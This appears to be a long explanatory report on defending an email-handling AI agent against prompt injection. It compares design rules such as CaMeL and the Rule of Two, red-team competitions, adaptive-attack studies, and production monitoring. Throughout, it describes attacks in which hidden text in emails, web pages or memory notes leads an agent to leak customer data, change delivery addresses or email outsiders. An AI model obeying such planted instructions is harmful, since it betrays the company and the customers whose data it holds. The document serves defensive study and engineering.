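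### Rules that limit the damage

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, so the designer has to remove one.

The mail assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. Removing the tools that send email and fetch web addresses may not be enough to stop data from leaving, since it can also get out through an image that loads automatically or a link that an employee clicks. The trifecta doesn't cover sabotage, such as a changed delivery address.

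Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers sabotage as well. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The mail assistant could comply in three ways:

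- **Give up untrustworthy inputs.** It reads email only from an approved list of senders, so it cannot help with new customers.
- **Give up private data.** It answers anyone's questions about products and opening hours, but cannot look up an order or change a record.
- **Give up outside effects.** It reads the email and the order, then drafts a reply for an employee to check and send.

The third option probably keeps most of the value. Meta also allows an agent to switch between configurations if the switch breaks the attack path. For example, the assistant could research a product question on the web, lose its fetching and sending tools, and only then gain access to the database. The designers would have to treat notes in the assistant's memory as untrusted input.

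A third rule came from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C cites with approval. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can ask the company for its prices, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email may look up prices. A customer can see their own orders, so after reading that customer's email, the assistant may look up those orders but nobody else's. If the prompt also includes a public web page, Brauchler's principle would leave the assistant with no privileges, because the page's author has none.

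Under this rule, a hostile customer can reach only their own data, and the assistant is more useful than it would be under a ban on all private data. But the rule works only if the company knows who wrote each email, and anyone can forge a sender's name. For websites with logins, NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* recommends that code attach the user's login session to every request the model makes, so that the existing access checks apply and the model never handles the credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take, and tells security teams to check on whose behalf an agent acts.

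### Separating planning from reading

The rules above mostly take tools away from a model that has read untrusted text. Another approach divides the work so that the component that chooses actions never reads that text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways of building agents on this principle, each of which gives up some generality. For the mail assistant, the patterns would work roughly like this:

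| Pattern | How the mail assistant would work | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an employee's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through email, which the model doesn't read |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before opening any email | Change the recipient or text of a planned message |
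| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only yes or no to "Is this a complaint?" | Get its own email misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second reads email without any tools | Corrupt the second model's answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading email, and ordinary code runs it | Corrupt the data the program handles |
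| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a database query, then loses sight of the request before writing the answer | Influence the query, if an employee pasted the text into the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also work through an email and calendar assistant, and find risks that remain even when its plan is fixed. A hostile email could make the assistant hide private information in an otherwise proper reply, using invisible characters that an employee approving the reply might not notice. They warn against exempting internal mail from approval, because an attacker could make the assistant email a colleague and ask them to ignore a security alert.

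CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system that writes a program first. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its three parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a restricted Python program. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools, and labels each piece of data so that it can check security policies before each call.

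Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about an order. The planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the order number in it.
3. Look up that order in the database.
4. Ask the quarantined model to draft a reply.
5. Send the reply to the address the email came from.

Hidden text can no longer obtain a list of the company's largest customers, because no step of the program produces that list. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return somebody else's order number, and the program would then send that order's details to the attacker. Preventing this requires a policy. The interpreter's labels show that the draft contains another customer's data, so the interpreter can refuse to send it to that address. CaMeL's structure therefore protects the sequence of actions, but the safety of the data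 depends on how well the policies are written.

### From benchmark results to proof

In 2025, Narisetty and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run, but the loss of seven percentage points in completed tasks seems modest.

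Harder tasks made that price look much higher. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and that all include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the shopper to log in first. They then ran agents with various defences under attack. These are some of the results, using OpenAI's GPT-4o except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model:

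| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text to help the model tell it apart | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Sets limits from an initial plan, with a validator to keep tasks going | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Restricts tools with rules that it updates during the task | 5.8% | 1.7% |
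| CaMeL | Follows a program that the model wrote beforehand | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. People who put design first would reply that an assistant that obeys one attack in eleven should not have access to a customer database.

Later results are less bleak. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in October on tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at planning for what they may find. Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

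The other advance in 2026 was a proof in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). The paper compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if the twin shares all of its leaks. An assistant can therefore count as secure even if it reveals its owner's free times to anyone who requests a meeting, because the twin reveals them too.

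Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that a simple measure achieves this security for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, code immediately withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call, and never gives those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows the injection. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the secret first.

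For the mail assistant, this would mean that an employee sends every reply. As Dongol points out, an agent that can't call any tools also passes the test, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

The assistant can have its sending tool back if an employee approves the exact message, because it can then send nothing else. If the employee approves only "the next email", a hidden instruction can use that approval to send private data, and the real reply then fails. Dongol found approval of the exact message secure against an outsider who sees the messages and their order. An outsider who could also time them might learn whether a secret happened to match the approved reply, which is a far smaller leak.

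### Losing functions people want

The AgentDyn results support the most common complaint about strict designs, that they remove the flexibility people want from an agent. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar, a task in which the sender's words have to determine what the assistant does. They consider it an open question which tasks of this kind can be secured.

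Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that no general-purpose agent is likely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so it is better to ask which useful agents can offer them. They think an email assistant's choice of actions will rarely need to depend on untrusted data. That seems right for requests like "tell my colleagues I'm on holiday", but less so for customer correspondence, where the assistant has to respond to what the customer wants.

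A fixed program can have branches, though. The designers could foresee complaints, delivery questions and changes of address, and write a safe procedure for each. A hostile email could trigger the wrong branch but couldn't add a new one. The change-of-address branch might send a confirmation request to the contact details already on file, and anything unexpected could go to an employee. A mail assistant built this way would probably keep most of its value, but an assistant meant to do anything its owner asks would lose much more.

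People can also approve actions that a strict design would otherwise block, but this only helps while they read the requests carefully. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so their results describe unattended agents.

### Harm without a tool

Permissions don't limit the harm a model can do with words alone. A stranger's email could make the assistant's summary say that a supplier has new bank details, and an employee might then pay the stranger, even though the assistant hasn't misused any tool. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's aims explicitly exclude such attacks, and Meta likewise says that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

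Designers can reduce this risk by restricting what the model returns. An attacker can do little with output that is limited to a number or a choice from a list, but a summary has to be free text to be useful. The company can also require a check before a person acts on the output, such as a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. This is also a design measure, although it concerns the business process more than the software.

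The argument applies less to mistakes that don't involve an attacker. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a product is safe for children, the error may come from the model itself. Restricting the assistant's permissions won't make its answers more accurate, so the company has to find out how often they are wrong.

### When the system doesn't match the design

A guarantee about a design applies to a real product only if the product meets the design's assumptions. Dongol lists seven, and several are easy to break in the mail assistant:

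- Every tool call and every read must pass through the code that checks it. A browser that the assistant can use directly would bypass that code.
- A new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text. The assistant's memory exists to do the opposite.
- Showing a reply to an employee must have no effect that an outsider can see. A screen that automatically loads images breaks this assumption, as EchoLeak demonstrated.
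- Outsiders must be unable to write to any source that the design trusts. A company calendar that accepts their invitations fails this test.

CaMeL's own code has a gap of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that its interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

They also found a problem when several secure agents work together. They gave CaMeL to three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent retrieved the data safely. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. That agent's planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

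Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with their method. The mail assistant's threat model assumes a single agent, so adding a second would need a new analysis even if both agents were secure.

These failures don't show that the approach is wrong. Engineers can find a missing check in ordinary code and fix it for good, which they cannot do with a model's tendency to obey hidden text. They can also choose designs in which a mistake blocks an action instead of allowing it. But they have to examine the finished system to find such mistakes, because a system can contain them even when its design diagram is correct.

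### Evidence that would weaken the case

Better models could undermine the first premise. In the multi-agent tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since a large red-teaming competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested. The GPT-5.5 result is also statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 250 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The case for strict designs would be much weaker if skilled attackers kept failing against an unprotected model after many thousands of attempts tailored to it.

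The case would also weaken if deterministic checks turned out to be as easy to defeat as filters. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this, using Progent and a weak open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the model that updates Progent's rules did no better, at 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers, whose firm builds security tools of this type, call the result preliminary because they tried only one kind of adaptive attack. They have not yet tested an attack that uses only actions the agent is allowed to take.

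The loss of usefulness depends on how often real work requires an agent to change its plan. This was true of 6 of the 97 tasks in one benchmark and all 60 in the other, but researchers chose both sets of tasks. A company could get a better estimate by taking a few hundred of its own customer emails and counting how many an assistant with fixed branches could handle.

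## The case for testing the running system

Counting how many real emails an assistant can handle is already a test. Many specialists think the most important facts about an AI product come only from running it, and they give more weight to one demonstrated failure than to fifty that have only been listed.

Their main argument is that a design diagram doesn't show how often an attack will succeed. The mail assistant's diagram shows that a stranger's email can lead to an outgoing message, and it looks the same whichever model the company buys. But models differ greatly in how often they obey hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which people attacked 13 models. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a seventeenfold difference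 that would matter to a company choosing between the two.

Running systems also have faults that nobody drew. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a test of a product that processed video. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could upload a malicious file to reach the service's internal resources. A data flow diagram would have shown a box for video processing, probably without a version number. (A software inventory might have caught this too.)

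The other argument for testing is that engineers are more likely to fix a problem they have seen demonstrated. Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the engineers who have to fix them also have products to ship. If a threat model shows that a stranger could obtain customer data, the engineers can argue about whether anyone would bother. It is harder to argue with a log of the assistant sending the data. In the video case, the product's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network. One example doesn't establish that demonstrations are better than threat models at getting problems fixed, but it seems likely.

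### How a red-team exercise runs

The testers first agree on the scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because testers who start with attack techniques are less likely to find anything that matters in practice. For the mail assistant, the harms might be customer data leaving the company and goods being sent to a false address. The testers would work on a copy of the system containing invented customer records.

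They also need to decide what the attacker knows and can do. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a con artist. Each choice makes some weaknesses easy to find and others nearly impossible. The mail assistant's weakest attacker can send emails and read the replies, while a former employee might also know the names of the tools and the company's instructions to the model.

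The tester then sends an email, looks at what the assistant did, changes the email and tries again. Once an attack works, the tester repeats it, because the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Microsoft's team records the system, actor, steps taken, weakness and impact for each finding. An entry for the mail assistant might say that a supplier sent an enquiry containing a false delivery address, the assistant saved the address because the code accepts notes from sessions with outside text, and a rival's goods went to the wrong address. The actor may mean no harm, and Microsoft's testers have posed as ordinary users, including people in distress seeking help from a chatbot.

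After the engineers make a change, the testers repeat the original attack and then look for a way around the fix. Suppose the company now limits outgoing mail to addresses in the customer database. The original attack fails, but a tester who stopped there would miss that the data can still leave inside a web address. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several such rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can itself introduce new risks.

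### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation specifies in advance much of what red teaming leaves open. Each of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios defines an ordinary task, where hostile text appears, a harmful action and the conditions for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read without the user noticing.

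In most scenarios, an attack must pass two checks to count as successful. Ordinary code checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scores how well the agent's reply hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply, so its score was 8.5%. The mail assistant's owners would care about a data leak whether or not anyone noticed it, so 16% would be the more useful figure for them.

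Using a model as a judge introduces its own errors. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming and evaluation tools and found that over half used AI scorers. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found no discussion of the scorers' reliability in the documentation. For the mail assistant, code could do most of the judging by checking whether an invented customer's phone number had left the system.

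The evaluators run each scenario several times in fresh sessions and calculate the attack success rate. They also need to know how well the agent works when nobody is attacking it. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a weak agent may have a low attack success rate because it can't complete the attacker's task either.

A score of zero may also mean that the test is broken. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) checked for this. Handwritten attacks on browser agents never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in 140 trials of multi-step tasks. With the same testing software, attacks on two older models succeeded 6% to 7% of the time on simpler tasks, so the software could detect successful attacks.

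### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. They advise red teams to scope their work by understanding what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same model presents far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

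They also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. The most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several components, and one red-teaming operation chained three steps to extract private user data. In another, a model that accepted both text and images was much easier to misuse through images. A design diagram would not reveal this difference, because it would show both inputs as similar arrows entering the model.

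Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which means running standard evaluations. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they measure harms that people have already defined. Red-teaming takes more human effort but can uncover new kinds of harm, which new benchmarks may then measure.

Automation lets testers run more tests and estimate how often a failure occurs. Microsoft developed PyRIT for this purpose. The open-source program generates attacks and scores the responses. Microsoft's team still relies on people to decide what matters, and to judge answers that require medical expertise or knowledge of another culture. Some harms are hard to measure. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

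Another lesson is that language models amplify old security risks, as the FFmpeg case shows, and add new ones. The last is that the work of securing AI systems never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

This is a team's account of its own work, with good examples of what red-teaming can find. It doesn't report how many vulnerabilities the team missed, so it provides little evidence about coverage.

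### Two public competitions

Competitions provide better numbers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran one in spring 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition on the same platform, probably the best comparison from 2026.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025, published in March 2026 |
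|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 competition, participants tried to make agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Every model failed in every scenario at some point. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. The mail assistant is exposed to the more successful kind of attack because it reads outside content all day.

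The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries, most failed in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked against at least one model, so a beginner would do worse, but attackers can copy what has worked for others.

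The later competition covered only indirect prompt injection and usually required participants to conceal the attack. Again, all 13 models failed. Even Claude Opus 4.5, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas most real attackers know less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks.

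The two competitions had different scenarios and success criteria, so their totals don't show whether agents became safer. But the large differences between models have persisted. In the November 2026 challenge listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

### What a clean score allows

Suppose a company tests its mail assistant and no attack succeeds. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

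(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. Saban's 140 clean trials give an upper bound of about 2.1% by this rule. Saban reports 2.6%, using a more cautious version with 0.025 in place of 0.05.

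If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, an attacker who makes *k* independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Under the two formulas, 1,000 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 95% chance of success. In general, a clean test can't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who tries as often as the testers did. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials.

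All this assumes that attempts are independent. When they aren't, the attacker's chance of success can be lower or higher. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always fool the assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance. An attacker who uses each failure to choose the next wording may do much better.

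Testers can make the same mistake as the attacker who repeats one email. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. If all 720 trials were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

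Both bounds were correct, but only for attacks like those in the test. Saban found a similar gap between browser and coding tasks. The two models that resisted every attack in the browser were much more vulnerable as coding agents, where the most successful attacks worked in 40 of 40 trials against one and 79 of 100 against the other.

### Attackers who adapt

Fixed tests use attacks that people wrote before they saw the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that used the result of each attempt to improve the next. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but these methods raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

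Some of the defences relied on instructions to the model, others on extra training, separate filters, or a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know. Li and colleagues also report results for two of them, Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones, and the rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. One of the filters held up best, with a rate of 71%. The SecAlign result weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that training may be the more practical defence, since the 9% they measured is weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker who keeps adjusting.

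Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

The high rates apply to a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they let the automated attacks see the filters' confidence scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that real attackers usually prefer methods that take little effort, and a weak filter may still stop those. But a company can't choose who attacks it, and a successful attack is easy to copy once someone has found it.

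Models have since improved, and by autumn 2026 fixed tests no longer revealed much about the best of them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether this meant developers had solved the problem.

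They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. The calls were mostly harmless in themselves, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. Sixteen attacking agents worked in pairs on each scenario and shared notes on what they had learned. This table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded, depending on which model did the attacking and how many queries it could make:

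| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The bottom row shows how misleading a perfect score can be. Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries in each, or up to 15,000 in all, and never succeeded. The rule of three would put Argon's failure rate below 0.02%. A stronger attacker with the same query limit succeeded in 13 scenarios.

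The same row suggests that the attackers learned as they went. If every query had the same independent probability of success, success in 13% of scenarios after 150 queries would imply about 26% after 320, but the actual figure was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain part of the difference.

The Gemini models ran without the defences that Google puts around them in its products, so these are not the rates that customers would face. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. So some of the strongest evidence from testing supports the people who put design first, at least on the question of what to build. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used deterministic checks to limit the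 agent's permissions.

### Attacks that nobody thought to try

Critics of testing can accept all these results and still object that a test covers only what its designers thought of. The mail assistant's testers, for instance, might concentrate on outgoing email and never try the tool that fetches web addresses. Zhang and colleagues made this objection to red-teaming, and Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, think that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

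One response is to open testing to more people with their own ideas. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection competition several times since late 2025. The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) puts the prize money in Gray Swan's new arena at $300,000.

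Another response is to automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. OpenAI built it because earlier red-teaming methods didn't scale and its latest models had saturated the common tests.

Zhu and Yang's system learns from failed attacks. It measures how close each one brought the agent to the harmful action and uses that to write better attacks. In a simulated office chat, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. A company that used the earlier method would have underestimated its risk.

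*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases on the first attempt and 42.9% within ten attempts. Human attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had an average success rate of 1.0% per attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because their average includes every exploratory attempt by every participant. The automated attacker also did poorly against Claude Opus 4.5, which people had broken.

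More attacks don't necessarily mean a wider search. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times, and reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the competition data, but one participant's template, with small changes, still accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A company that counted these as 63 separate problems would misjudge both how many problems it had and how thoroughly its testers had searched.

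Testing cannot prove that a system has no undiscovered weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues say that evaluators can at most try hard to break a defence and fail. A company can still decide when to stop testing by comparing the cost of finding another attack with what an attacker would gain, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. It would need to revisit that decision often, because a stronger model can make the next attack much cheaper to find.

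People also choose the goals of automated attackers and build the situations they work in. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers insert text once, and the test scores only the agent's next turn. Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios have the same limit. Neither test would catch an email that plants a false note in the mail assistant's memory and causes harm a week later. Six of the assistant's twelve paths run through its memory, and they would go untested unless somebody thought to include them in the scope.

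## The case for watching the system in production

People who put monitoring first expect some failures whatever designers and testers do, and they want companies to find them quickly and limit the damage. A false note in the mail assistant's memory, for example, might escape every test. But if the company records what the assistant saves, reads and changes, an employee who spots a wrong delivery address can trace it back to the note, even if nobody had imagined that attack.

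### Failure as a normal condition

Zhang and colleagues' February 2026 position paper starts from the old observation that no complex software is free of defects. Language models make this worse because engineers can't prove that a model will behave as intended, which they can do for ordinary code. (Dongol's proof concerns the code around a model.) Many companies already accept that some staff computers will be compromised, so they use "endpoint detection and response", in which a team watches the machines continuously and follows a set procedure when something looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues want an equivalent for AI applications.

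Existing monitoring tools probably won't be enough, because conventional faults usually have visible symptoms such as a crash or an error code. A hijacked mail assistant sends a well-formed email with valid credentials, and only the content and the events leading up to it are wrong.

Testing before release can't remove the need for monitoring in production. Test conditions differ from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, adds that a model may respond differently even to the same input. Some failures also stay hidden until a particular situation arises. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a model tampered with so that it misbehaves only when it meets a certain trigger. If the trigger occurs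 only in certain real workflows, tests will probably miss it.

The system changes after release too. The supplier may update the model, and a sales manager may ask for the notes field that adds six paths to the mail assistant. Zhang and colleagues imagine a faulty data pipeline that refreshes a legal assistant's document index with outdated case law. The assistant then cites superseded rulings, although its model and code have not changed.

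Their paper covers fourteen categories of threat:

- **Misleading the model:** prompt injection, inputs disguised to evade safety checks, and gradual manipulation over many steps
- **Overloading the system:** excessive requests and endless loops
- **Corrupting it while it runs:** poisoned data and poisoned models
- **Extracting information:** leaks of sensitive data, leaks between users or sessions, recovery of training data, and theft of the model
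- **Hiding where text came from:** removal of watermarks and similar marks
- **Failures in ordinary use:** drift in the model's behaviour, misinformation, and misuse of the application

Leaks between sessions are easy to overlook in a design. Suppose the mail assistant saves answers to common questions for reuse, and two employees ask, "What is the status of my latest case?" If it files each answer under the question alone, the second employee gets the first employee's answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting a unique invented phrase in one session and watching for it in others.

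The paper explains what to monitor for each category, but it doesn't test how many attacks this monitoring would catch, which has to be measured on systems in use.

### What to record

For the mail assistant, the proposals in the paper would lead to a log roughly like this:

| Step | What the company records | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An email or web page arrives | The raw text, its source, and any invisible characters | Instructions hidden from human readers |
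| The client retrieves a note or customer record | Which item it was, who wrote it, and when it last changed | A recently altered item, or one that often precedes bad outcomes |
| The client assembles the prompt | The order and origin of each part | Outside text at the end, where the model is more likely to obey it |
| The model requests a tool | The tool and the exact values requested | An unusual recipient, or far more calls than normal |
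| The client runs the tool | The permissions used, the person it acted for, and the result | Someone with few privileges using the assistant's greater ones |
| The assistant saves a note | The text, the session, and what the model had read | A stranger's words entering the memory |
| A message goes out | The text, recipient, attachments, and any approval | Private data, or an action that skipped approval |

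The log entries need to be linked to be useful. Suppose a customer's goods go to the wrong address. An investigator finds the change to the customer's record and sees that the prompt that led to it included note 812 from the assistant's memory. The log for that note shows that the assistant saved it six days earlier, after reading a supplier's email. The investigator can then search for every other reply that used the note. Zhang and colleagues would make this possible by labelling each response with the memory entries used to produce it.

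### From the log to an alert

Alerts based on fixed rules need the fewest resources. The company could raise an alert whenever the assistant changes a delivery address without an employee's approval or makes more than 20 tool calls for a single email. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they detect only behaviour that someone anticipated and wrote a rule for.

Anomaly scores measure how unusual an event is. One method converts each email into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures how far that list is from the lists for the company's normal mail. This can catch an attack that no rule describes. It can also flag a harmless email in Portuguese if the company rarely receives any, and it can miss an attack that reads like an ordinary enquiry.

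A second model can read the whole exchange and judge whether the assistant did what the employee asked. It can catch an action that breaks no rule but makes no sense for the task. But it is slower and more expensive, and it may have to read the same hostile text that fooled the assistant.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running lightweight checks on everything and using a model only for risky or unclear cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such layers. Probes first check the model's internal activity for warning signs. A model then reviews the case, an investigative agent examines it, and a further automated investigation can follow before people respond.

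When an alert looks serious, the company can block an action that hasn't happened yet, revoke the assistant's database credentials while someone investigates, or undo damage by restoring the old delivery address and deleting the false note. Deng and colleagues add that a system made up of several agents should be able to isolate a suspicious one. The company should choose between these responses in advance. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

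### Ten thousand alerts for 95 attacks

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million interactions are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It raises 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

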